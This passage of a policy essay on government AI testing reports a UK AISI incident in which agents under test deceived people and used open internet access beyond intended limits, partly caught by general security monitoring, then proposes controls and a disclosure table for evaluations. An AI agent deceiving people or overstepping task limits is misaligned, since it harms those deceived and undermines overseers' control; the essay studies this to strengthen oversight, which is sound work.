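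UK AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the intended limits. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people or use the open internet to solve the task. But agents also went beyond the limits in some runs where they had the information they needed, so the mistake does not fully explain their behaviour.

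The activity took place between July 25 and 28. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of a security alert on July 28, but the alert came from general security monitoring, not live monitoring of the test. The agents used internet access that the institute had given them. They did not break out of their isolated environment, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes.

A short pre-release test with the same settings could have gone wrong in the same way. Permanent access raises the total risk because it allows more runs with unprotected models, including work like this comparison of test environments. But it also gives staff more time to build and check controls before a deadline. UK AISI is now adding tighter network limits and live monitoring that can block actions. It is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route, auditing earlier tests,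 and planning an outside review by METR.

A standing agreement should require such controls before a developer removes a model's safeguards. It should also specify who can stop a test, who must warn affected people, and how soon the institute must tell the developer. UK AISI has published an account of its own mistakes, which gives other testers a reason to check their controls.

### Access mistaken for approval

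A company could truthfully announce that a government institute has permanent access to its models, even if the institute has not tested the latest one. Charnock and colleagues warn that saying only that a review took place could create a false sense of security. Readers might assume that the testers found nothing serious or that the company fixed whatever they found.

Even a completed test may show less than it seems to. Sayash Kapoor, an AI evaluation researcher, told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so a claim that it "passed" means little unless the testers explain what they checked.

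The institute and the developer should publish a short notice for each important version, including versions that the institute did not test.

| What the notice should disclose | Misunderstanding it would prevent |
|---|---|
| The exact model and safeguard versions, with test dates | That an old result covers the current product |
| The risks tested and those left out | That a cyber test also covered biological weapons |
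| The depth of access and the hours of work | That a brief test was a thorough search |
| The main findings and their uncertainty | That finding no flaw means there are none |
| Which repairs the testers checked | That a reported flaw is a repaired flaw |
| Any limits on publication, and whether redactions affect the conclusions | That the public has seen everything important |

Developers should be able to correct factual errors, but, as in reports by embedded evaluators, redactions should protect secrets, not hide unwelcome findings. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but using it would leave the public with only the kind of bare statement they warn about. If a company used the clause,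 the public notice of the review should say so.
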